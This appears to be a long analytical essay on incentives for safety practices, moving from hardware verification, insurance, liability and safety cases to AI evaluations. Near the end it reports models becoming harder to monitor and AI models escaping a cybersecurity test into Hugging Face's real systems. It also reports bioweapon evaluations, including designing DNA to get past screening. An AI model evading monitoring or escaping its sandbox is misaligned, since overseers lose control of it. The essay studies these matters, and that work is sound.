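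Intel first called the Pentium FDIV bug "an extremely minor technical problem". According to Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*, Intel claimed the error would occur once every 27,000 years, while IBM put it at once every 24 days and stopped selling Pentium computers. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000. Both companies had a commercial interest, since Intel made the Pentium and IBM was backing a rival chip, the PowerPC. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips, which cost it $475 million.

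Most software companies never face a bill like this. They can usually send out a corrected version for almost nothing, but Intel had to make and deliver new chips. It also had a customer that could judge the fault and bought enough chips to make Intel care. Even a 1% chance of another such loss would justify spending up to $4.75 million to prevent it.

Intel came to run every design through equivalence checking before manufacture. This method proves that two descriptions of the same circuit, such as the engineers' code and the detailed layout, behave identically. Intel also began routinely proving that more than 3,000 basic operations were correct in the part of its processors that does calculations.

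The title of Fix (2008), *Fifteen Years of Formal Property Verification in Intel*, implies that this work began in about 1993, before the fault became public, so the $475 million loss did not start it. IBM's checking tool RuleBase also dates from 1993. The loss may well have persuaded Intel to spend more, but there is no record of what Intel would have spent without it.

Chips also suit automatic checking, because a circuit has a fixed number of parts and arithmetic defines the right answer to a division. Equivalence checking, which compares two descriptions of a circuit, doesn't require a separate specification because one description serves as the specification for the other. Intel's tools became easy enough for every design engineer to use.

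Another method, property verification, requires engineers to state what the circuit must do, and it has spread less evenly. *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* (KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues, 2022) describes a campaign to promote formal verification in Intel's graphics group, where adoption was still low. Intel had already paid for the Pentium fault, so that loss alone can't explain why one method reached every design while another needed a campaign. A fault in a graphics chip may cost less than a wrong division, which could account for part of the difference. Most likely, expensive failures made Intel willing to pay for verification, and the nature of each design determined where it was practical. If so, making software companies pay for more of their failures would mainly spread the methods that already suit their products.

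### What liability and insurance have done for security

Data breaches offer a partial test of this in software. In 2002 California passed a law that made companies report breaches of personal information, and people who learned their data had been stolen began to sue. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, more than on investigating the breach. Companies bought insurance against these costs.

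The US government hoped that insurers would then improve security by learning from claims which precautions worked and offering discounts for them, much as fire insurers encourage sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this mostly did not happen. Companies kept many incidents quiet, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Insurers also relied on questionnaires, which can show that a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly. Most simply set premiums by revenue and industry.

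Insurance can make companies less careful if premiums don't reflect the precautions they take. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of a $10 million breach, and a precaution costing $100,000 a year would halve that chance. The precaution reduces expected losses by $250,000 a year, so an uninsured company should buy it. If a policy covers 90% of the loss and the premium stays the same either way, the company saves only $25,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy the precaution.

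Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on questionnaires. They have also agreed to require certain precautions, such as multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' worries with making that precaution standard. Trout notes that even crude premiums rise with a company's size, which discourages companies from taking on unlimited risk. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but did the research before joining it.

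In an older success, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories after new laws in the 1910s made employers liable for injuries at work. Trout attributes a 50% fall in injury rates between 1926 and 1945 to better technology and safety practices. Insurers were probably not the only cause, but their inspectors could at least check whether a machine had a guard.

The newer evidence also covers precautions an insurer can check. A scan can often detect a missing software update, but it can't easily show whether a company has written the right specification or left out an important test. Trout accepts that insurance needs help from public policy, including rules on disclosure. Without such rules, insurers sometimes supply lawyers who stop investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This makes the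 company less likely to lose a lawsuit but more likely to suffer the same breach again.

A company also can't pay more in damages than it has. If a failure does $50 billion of harm and the company responsible is worth $2 billion, it loses at most $2 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance can raise this limit, but Trout reports that leading AI companies already can't buy enough cover.

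### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised product liability directive applies to software, including AI systems, sold from 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, meaning that a maker must pay for harm caused by a defective product however careful the maker was. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires (Council of the EU, 2024). Makers can also be liable for failing to provide a necessary safety update. They cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract, so an "as is" clause does not protect them against these claims.

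The directive also helps injured people who can't inspect how the product works. A court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the maker fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that one is likely. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

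Only individuals can claim, however, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, and neither does data used for work. The small business that lost $50,000 through its accounting program would have no claim under the directive. The photo app's users might have one, because they lost personal pictures. But at the odds used earlier, a $3 million proof would save the company money only if a failure would cost it more than $100 million, so a million users would each have to recover over $100.

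EU countries have to put the directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament have called for new rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

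Under the directive, a maker can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow the defect to be discovered. Inside Privacy reported in August 2026 that Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries planned to keep this defence, while Finland's draft law left it out. The defence depends on what was discoverable, whether or not the company knew about it, so a court might reject it if a published method would have found the fault, even if the company had never used that method. Cheap AI-written proofs would then make the defence harder to use, but no court has yet decided the point.

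## When a rule requires the practice

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens and leaves the company to work out how to prevent it. A safety standard applies before anyone uses the product. If every competitor has to comply, none can launch sooner by skipping the work. But a company may comply either by redesigning a dangerous part or merely by producing paperwork.

### How a standard becomes binding

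A standard has force only when someone who can block a sale requires it. In civil aviation, that is the regulator, which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. In defence, the customer writes the standard into the contract. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant, depends on both regulators and customers to require it.

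De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016) explain in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* that third parties, such as certification authorities, assess many safety-critical systems. The developer hands over test results, specifications, safety analyses and sometimes the code, and the assessor decides whether they satisfy the standard.

The main standards treat formal methods quite differently:

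| Standard | Who demands it | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aviation regulators | Permitted |
| IEC 61508 | Regulators and customers in many industries | Highly recommended for the most critical software |
| British defence standard 00-55, 1991 and 1997 editions | The Ministry of Defence, as customer | Required |
| British defence standard 00-56, from 2005 | The Ministry of Defence, as customer | The supplier's choice, which it must justify |

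DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how developers can use formal methods to meet some of the standard's objectives, including some they would otherwise meet by testing. Developers can still get software approved without writing a proof, so they have a reason to choose proof only where it costs less than the tests it replaces.

Under IEC 61508, a developer that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to give a reason the assessor will accept. With formal methods, it's unclear what counts as using the technique because, as Ladkin points out in *The Use of Formal Methods*, the term covers a whole class of techniques and the IEC has no standard for them. Suppose a company lets a summer intern learn a proof tool by proving that its design meets the requirements, and its engineers later change the design. The company has arguably used formal methods, although nobody has proved anything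 about the product it sells.

Ladkin and other software engineers therefore listed 26 specific tasks for which mature methods exist. They include proving that a design meets its requirements and proving that code is free of certain run-time errors, such as dividing by zero. For each task, an assessor can ask whether the developer has done it and where the result is.

### Britain's mandate for formal methods

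British defence standard 00-55 is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a powerful customer requires formal methods. The Ministry of Defence issued it as an interim standard on 5 April 1991. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, noted that it mandated formal methods across a large and influential industry. The standard was controversial from the start, and *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes it as a forum for the fears and hopes of British safety engineers. The second edition, the Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997), kept the requirement.

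The mandate lasted about 14 years. In January 2005 the ministry released a new edition of its general safety standard, 00-56. Hamilton explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* that the new edition stopped prescribing particular processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems in safety cases. Jolliffe (2014) writes in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005, though Intertek Inform's catalogue entry for *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997) lists it as superseded by another standard on 17 December 2004.

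Hamilton says the main advantage of the change is flexibility, especially for systems that use commercial products. A supplier that builds a radar display on a commercial operating system usually has no formal specification of that operating system and no right to see its code. A strict mandate would require the supplier to write its own operating system or ask for an exemption, while a goal-based rule allows it to argue that the display is safe even if the operating system crashes.

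But suppliers then had to work out what evidence would satisfy the ministry. In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues introduced extra guidance on how software could comply with 00-56. Jolliffe reports that, despite several attempts, adequate guidance on software had "proved elusive". Engineers kept downloading the obsolete 00-55, which remained one of the most popular defence standards, and the ministry decided to reissue it in a new form. In July 2021, the ministry published a further edition, which covers programmable parts of defence systems.

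This history shows that a large customer can demand formal methods, but may drop the demand once it makes ready-made products hard to buy. The dates can't show how many suppliers did the work seriously, or whether British weapons became safer as a result.

Voluntary use can also fade. Jones and Thomas (2022), in *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK*, describe how IBM's laboratory at Hursley worked with Oxford University from the early 1980s to 1993 to apply the formal notation Z to a system that processes transactions for banks and shops. The system had more than half a million lines of code, and the project won a national award for technology in 1992. When some of the people involved met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at the laboratory. No rule had required IBM to keep using it. Jones worked on the project and writes as a supporter who believes that formal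 methods are essential.

### The Nimrod safety case

A goal-based rule is only as good as the safety cases that companies write under it. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling, run back along the fuselage and reached a hot-air pipe.

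The Nimrod had a safety case. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, which quotes the official inquiry, it took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost over £400,000. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares some of its claims with the real aircraft:

| What the safety case claimed | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
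| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

If the leak figure was a rate per aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have to fly day and night to produce one leak a fortnight. The safety case also overlooked a valve just in front of the area where the fire started. Earlier flights had shown that the valve could release fuel during refuelling and the fuel could get back inside the aircraft further along.

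People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected several of these errors, but very few people at the fleet's base knew the safety case existed. The complete version was available on only one computer terminal, at a site owned by the manufacturer, BAE Systems.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the inquiry, which the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Haddon-Cave's report into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 blames three organisations for letting the safety case through:

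- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It deliberately did not tell its customer how many.
- The ministry's Nimrod team put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later rated the fatal hazard "tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

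BAE replied that nobody would ever conclusively determine the cause of the accident, and QinetiQ promised to learn from the report, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

The underlying assumption was that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Readers of a safety case are supposed to start by assuming the system is unsafe. Because these readers assumed it was safe, they had little reason to look for mistakes. The ministry was also distracted by financial targets, which *The Nimrod Review* found had displaced safety as a priority. Its logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years.

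QinetiQ's client was the ministry's team, so the obvious incentive for auditors to be lenient when a developer chooses and pays them doesn't explain its failure. But the team also wanted to finish the task, which shows that an adviser independent of the manufacturer can still have a client that doesn't want to hear bad news.

### The case for keeping safety cases

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called safety cases "invaluable", although he attacked the "paper safety" of long, obscure documents written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. The review had recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, keep them short and give crews and maintenance staff a major part in the work. It also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of setting out to show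 that there were none.

Haddon-Cave pointed out that an earlier inquiry, into the rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, had heard many of the same complaints as those about Nimrod. One former railway inspector said that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice.

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, still requires safety cases under that name. It argues in its manual that the operator of a system understands it best and should be responsible for finding the risks, since regulators can't keep detailed rules up to date with technology. But after about ten years of criticism of safety cases, the authority admitted in the same manual that they were still all too often just a store of evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim that the aircraft was safe.

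*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews safety cases in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. It finds that industries adopted safety cases because the idea seemed sensible, without empirical evidence that it worked. Civil aviation has very few accidents and does not require a safety case to certify an aircraft. In favour of safety cases, the paper cites a study of oil and gas companies in Australia and New Zealand, where people still considered them the most effective approach despite problems in carrying them out. This finding is the opinion of people with experience, not a measurement of accidents.

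### What practitioners say

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar documents. Twelve gave compliance with a standard, regulation or contract as a motive. Twelve, including some of the same people, wanted to set out their arguments in an organised way.

A rule can make a company write safety documents without making it look for flaws in them. One interviewee's company began writing safety cases purely because a standard required them, and produced one for each release of its product. The team found about 25 problems it had not seen before only when it later started looking for "defeaters", which are reasons why an argument might be wrong. About a dozen of these problems were hard to fix.

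All 19 interviewees used some form of review, but only five described systematically checking whether each step in the argument followed from the evidence. Twelve had used defeaters. Only two had calculated a numerical confidence level for a real system, and 13 disliked such calculations. Nobody could say whether a score of 0.82, though it looks precise, was high enough to release a product.

Only six interviewees said they had used the results of these checks to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers, regulators and others. The interviewers did not ask everyone directly about deployment, so the true number may be higher than six. Even so, a standard can require a safety case without requiring anyone to act on its conclusions.

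Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people, including two assessors at a US government agency. Seven said a clear structure helped developers and assessors understand each other. The biggest difficulty was navigating a large safety case, followed by keeping it up to date and finding people with the skill to write a convincing argument. Users of formal methods also complain about scale, changes and scarce skills.

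Updating may be a bigger problem than nine interviews can show. De la Vara and colleagues received 97 valid survey responses from people in 28 countries who had worked on changes to safety evidence. Of the 73 who answered a question about how often such changes affected safety cases, 21 said never or in only a few projects. That is surprisingly infrequent, because a safety case typically refers to hundreds of documents, many of which change during a project. People also did most of the checking by reading documents and asking colleagues, and poor tools were the most common complaint.

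There may be an innocent explanation, since a change to a document does not always affect the argument, and some companies write the safety case after most of the changes are over. But writing it late causes another problem, which Tim Kelly of the University of York called the "apologetic safety case". If the author finds a serious fault after the design is final, a redesign may be too expensive, so the author looks for a reason why the fault is acceptable.

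### Rules that changed engineering and rules that produced paper

These cases differ in too many ways to prove what makes a rule work, but one notable difference is whether the rule requires a result or an activity. "Use formal methods" requires an activity, which an intern can carry out without affecting the product. Ladkin proposes that standards should instead require a rigorous demonstration that the design meets its requirements, that the source code implements the design, and that the program running on the machine matches the source code. If a developer fails to produce any of these, an assessor can point to what is missing.

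The timing of a safety case determines what a developer can still change. In the 1980s, a British public inquiry spent almost two years considering an American type of nuclear reactor, relying largely on a safety case written before construction. At that stage, changing the design meant changing drawings. The Nimrod's safety case came more than 30 years after the first aircraft entered service, when fixing a design flaw meant modifying or grounding a fleet.

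The assessor's willingness to reject bad work may matter most, because it changes what a company gains by cutting corners. Suppose a thorough safety case costs £1 million and a superficial one costs £100,000. If the assessor rejects the superficial one, the delay costs the company another £5 million. With r as the chance of rejection, and leaving aside the benefits of a safer product, the thorough one is cheaper when:

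```
£100,000 + r × £5 million > £1 million
r > 18%
```

If the assessor catches only one superficial safety case in 20, submitting one costs the company £350,000 on average, about a third of the price of doing the work properly. The company would then comply with the rule but produce mostly paperwork. For the Nimrod, the chance of detection, r, was close to zero because the adviser did not read the reports.

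Raising r above 18% requires assessors with the time and knowledge to find the flaw in an argument. Sujan and colleagues found that many industries had only vague criteria for accepting a safety case, and that stretched regulators could struggle to build the necessary expertise. They also found that researchers had historically paid more attention to writing safety cases than to reviewing them.

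## How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Some of the software companies studied so far, such as Google and Facebook, also build large AI models, but the studies looked at their ordinary code. Applying the findings to AI companies takes an argument like this:

1. A barrier, such as a shortage of skills, stopped software companies from adopting a practice.
2. The same condition exists at AI companies.
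3. Nothing at AI companies offsets it.
4. So the barrier will hold back similar practices there too.

The argument depends on all three of its premises. If each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 51%. But even if a premise is false, AI companies may not adopt the practice. For example, a company with plenty of skilled staff may still skip it because a rival is about to launch.

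### Did the barriers cause the problem in software?

The evidence is strongest for poor timing and cost. Facebook's developers fixed far more of Infer's warnings once the warnings appeared in code review, and the seL4 team measured cost directly. The evidence for a skills shortage is weaker because it comes mostly from what engineers said. The evidence for incentives is stronger than that for skills but weaker than that for timing and cost, and consists of sound theory and a few suggestive comparisons.

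Arguments from history more generally risk drawing lessons from a single case and a biased record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions this risk in its review of work comparing AI with nuclear technology. The software record has many cases, but any lesson from Britain's mandate for formal methods rests on just one. Companies are also more likely to publish their successes than their abandoned pilots.

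### Do AI companies face the same conditions?

The general problem, at least, seems to be the same for AI developers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

Incentives are the barrier that applies most directly to AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that many AI harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake sexual images, so companies may invest too little in preventing them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that incentives in AI safety can resemble those in information security.

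Other industries have offset such incentives. Drug companies also compete to reach the market first, but regulators require extensive testing, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a proven record. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argued that AI development lacked these protections. The EU's new product liability rules provide one such protection, but only for individuals and certain kinds of damage.

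Competition may be even stronger among AI developers than in ordinary software. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former staff of leading AI companies. Ten of the 25 brought up financial pressure to release models, and one, a startup founder, said the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. An experimental game is very different from decision-making at a company, but the result suggests that the company in second place may be the first to cut its testing.

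### What is different about AI companies

Industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to a Stanford report cited in *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026). The leading AI companies are rich and employ many of the people who invent evaluations and interpretability methods, which should help adoption. A skills shortage is therefore a poor explanation for these companies skipping an evaluation. It is a better explanation for them skipping a safety case, because most people who have written safety cases work in older industries. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) found that AI researchers had done little to adapt methods from software safety.

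AI models change quickly, which makes safety practices harder to adopt. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that engineers freeze aircraft software after certification, whereas AI developers keep retraining their models and connecting them to new tools. Suppose a company releases a new model every four months and needs three months to write a safety case for each one. If the writers start on release day, each case will be up to date for only a month. Frequent changes are less of a problem for automatic tests, which a company can easily rerun.

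Nobody can fully specify safe behaviour, which is another difficulty. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that calling software safe means nothing without considering where people will use it. A pacemaker has one use, but people use a general-purpose model for homework, medical questions and writing code. The model's developer can at least test for particular dangers.

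AI's ability to do some of the work could help or hinder the adoption of safety practices. It has already greatly reduced the work needed for proofs, and it could also write tests and draft safety cases. But it may help developers build new models faster by just as much, leaving no more time to check each one. One professor told Field and colleagues that humans would become the bottleneck in AI research and that companies would try to remove them.

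The worst outcomes could harm everyone, including the people who build the models. Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, so AI companies may have more staff who want safety work than most software companies do. But a company still can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a practice costs $50 million and reduces the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000:

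| | Expected saving | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 billion | Yes |
| A company worth $1 trillion | At most $100 million | Possibly |
| A company worth $100 billion | At most $10 million | No |

A very valuable company has more reason to be careful because it has more to lose. But if the practice also delayed a launch at a cost of $200 million, even the trillion-dollar company would lose money by adopting it.

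AI companies can also benefit from a model without releasing it. Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to reserve more of the best coding or research models for internal use. A company that runs its checks only before a public launch would miss the risks from these models.

Finally, the AI practices are new. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries took decades to follow. So low adoption at AI companies after a few years is weaker evidence of a lasting barrier than the neglect of formal methods after half a century.

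### The nearest case: responsible-AI teams

Since about 2018, technology companies have employed "responsible AI" teams to make AI systems fairer, more transparent and more respectful of privacy. These teams work on machine learning inside companies that want to launch products quickly, so their experience resembles that of AI developers more closely than aircraft engineers' experience does.

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people at 10 major companies and surveyed 267 others for an early study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018). Only 21% of those surveyed said their team gave fairness a lot of priority, while 36% said it gave none. Most interviewees' teams had no measure of fairness to track, and their companies generally did not reward the work. Teams often learned of serious problems from customers or the press, or, as one engineer put it,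 "if someone raises hell online". The researchers had sought out teams whose products had received bad publicity, so typical teams may have been doing less.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports similar complaints from 26 people interviewed in late 2019 at 19 organisations. Eleven of them did responsible AI work in their own time, outside their official jobs. Most of the organisations acted only under pressure from the media or regulators. At a workshop after the interviews, several groups wanted the power to veto an AI system without being overruled.

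Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 21 of whom had worked on AI ethics. They found that product teams were mostly agreeable, so ill will doesn't seem to have been the problem. But the teams had launch dates to meet, and their companies judged them on measures such as revenue and number of users. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. When ethics staff recommended fairness tools, engineers asked what score a model needed to pass, and often there was no clear answer. This is the specification problem again, though fairness is a much narrower area than safety as a whole.

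More recent studies show that staff may not follow a company's process if they see no reason to. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed one organisation in 2023 where data scientists largely ignored the responsible-AI templates. One developer would use them only if the company required it, and another team filled them in afterwards to satisfy clients. In a subsequent experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read surprising stories about harm from their own kind of product spent ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary ones. So motivation can matter even when the tools stay the same, though the experiment didn't test whether anyone later changed a product.

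*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) comes closer to the work of today's AI companies. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China involved in red teaming, or attacking an AI system to find its faults before others do. Testing often began only after developers had built the system, when fixing a basic flaw would delay the launch. One tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the system's defenders win. An engineer at another company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. The sample included students and university researchers, and China's rules differ from those elsewhere, so these accounts show what can happen but not how common it is.

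Conditions have improved since the first studies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. Those from 2023 onwards describe dedicated jobs, regular fairness tests and tools that teams adapt to their own products. Some of the change could be because the studies interviewed different people, but 26 people interviewed for one study in 2020 and again in 2023 also saw companies taking responsible AI more seriously. Staff often won support by pointing to regulation, including laws not yet in force.

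Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Startups had particular trouble. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a startup where a single officer did the governance work and involved colleagues by adding a 90-minute workshop to a planning meeting.

The pattern resembles that in software, where practices can become routine without becoming binding. Deng and colleagues caution that most of the studies do not focus on generative AI, and that it is unclear whether the findings apply to companies developing large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies may also take the risk of a model helping someone make a weapon more seriously than the risk of a model being biased.

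### What the software record predicts

If the comparison holds, AI companies should adopt evaluations most widely, because they have the skills and can repeat many of the tests cheaply. Safety cases should spread more slowly, and interpretability should spread where it helps engineers with work they already do. Competition should make companies less likely to stop a launch because of any of the three.

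The table gives more specific predictions for the period up to December 2026. Some of the outcomes are already known, including that three companies strengthened safeguards in 2025 after evaluations and that few developers write safety cases. A correct prediction therefore deserves less credit than one made in 2020 would, but a wrong one is still evidence against the comparison.

| Barrier | Evaluations | Safety cases | Interpretability |
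|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Companies run automatic tests on every major model but tests with human volunteers on only a few | No company writes a complete new case for every major model | Companies study selected behaviours and fully explain no large model |
| Skills | Large companies rarely blame a lack of skilled staff for skipping tests | Companies rely on people from older industries | Only the largest developers have sizeable teams |
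| Poor fit with daily work | Automatic tests during development spread further than long studies before launch | Companies write them after the main design decisions | Monitoring and debugging tools spread faster than attempts at full explanation |
| Weak evidence | Companies rely on tests that nobody has shown to predict real harm | Reviewers disagree about when a case is good enough | No company approves a model mainly because of interpretability results |
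| Harm falls on others | No company delays a launch by months over a test result unless a government insists | Most companies publish none unless a law or customer requires it | Companies favour work that also improves their products |
| No full specification | Companies set limits for named dangers, not for safe behaviour in general | Cases cover particular harms and never all of a model's behaviour | Tools find known kinds of fault but can't rule out others |
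| Rules that reward paperwork | New laws lead to more published results but few changed launches | Regulators reject almost none | Laws that don't mention it have little effect on its use |

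## Evaluations at AI companies

As expected, the largest AI developers now test their major models routinely. They are much vaguer about which results would be bad enough to stop a launch.

### From a feared harm to a decision

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) shows how an evaluation for biological weapons works.

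Anthropic starts by naming the harm it fears, in this case that the model might significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon.

Testers give models tasks that stand in for parts of making a weapon, because they can't let anyone make a real one. Mythos 5.1 had to write a start-to-finish plan for acquiring a pathogen, answer virology questions that included images, and design DNA fragments that would get past DNA sellers' checks.

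The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would score badly even if it could fulfill them, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version without that training. That version still refused occasionally, but Anthropic doubts that this affected its conclusions.

| Test | Mythos 5.1's score | Level Anthropic calls notable |
|---|---|---|
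| Planning task 1 | 0.81 | Above 0.80 |
| Planning task 2 | 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| DNA design | 1 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 pathogens |

Three of the four results were notable, but Anthropic has no formula for judging the feared harm from them. The company found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with filters that block dangerous answers, and limited the less restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

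The threshold for helping to create new weapons is even less exact. A model crosses it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists such a project would need. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, graders could not reliably tell the work of general biologists using the model from that of specialists using it. Anthropic decided, with some uncertainty, that the model was below the threshold, but someone else could have read the crop exercise as a sign that it was close.

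Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that such decisions rest on "vibes". Graders estimated that a team would need 15 working days to reproduce one set of results without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for another recent model. Mowshowitz agrees that this didn't cross the threshold, but wants to know what number would have.

Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, reached the top of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, according to its *System Card* (2026). Once models get nearly everything right on a test, it can't show how much more capable the next one is. Anthropic therefore relies more on judgement, drawing on trends, expert opinion and reports from its own staff.

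A company can reinterpret a limit after seeing the score. In a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had outgrown the test and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but they also applied before the test. A limit doesn't constrain a company that raises such objections only when a model reaches it.

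### How often companies test and publish

Anthropic routinely tests its models and publishes the results. Between April and September 2026 it published system cards for at least five releases, including the *System Card* (2026) for the mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, neither of which was its most capable model. Governments also test models, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

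Companies also publish some unwelcome results. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, according to the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

Companies published system cards less consistently in 2025. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March but published its model card, Google's version of a system card, only some weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The same month, the Financial Times reported that people who once had months to test OpenAI's models now sometimes had days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

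These answers are plausible, but each lets the company decide when its own promises apply. A model that thousands of people can use may do harm even if its maker calls it experimental. Automation can shorten tests run by computer, but not a trial in which volunteers need weeks to complete a task. Most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### Tests that reached real systems

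Running a dangerous test safely takes different skills from designing one. In a common cybersecurity test, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, which it described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026):

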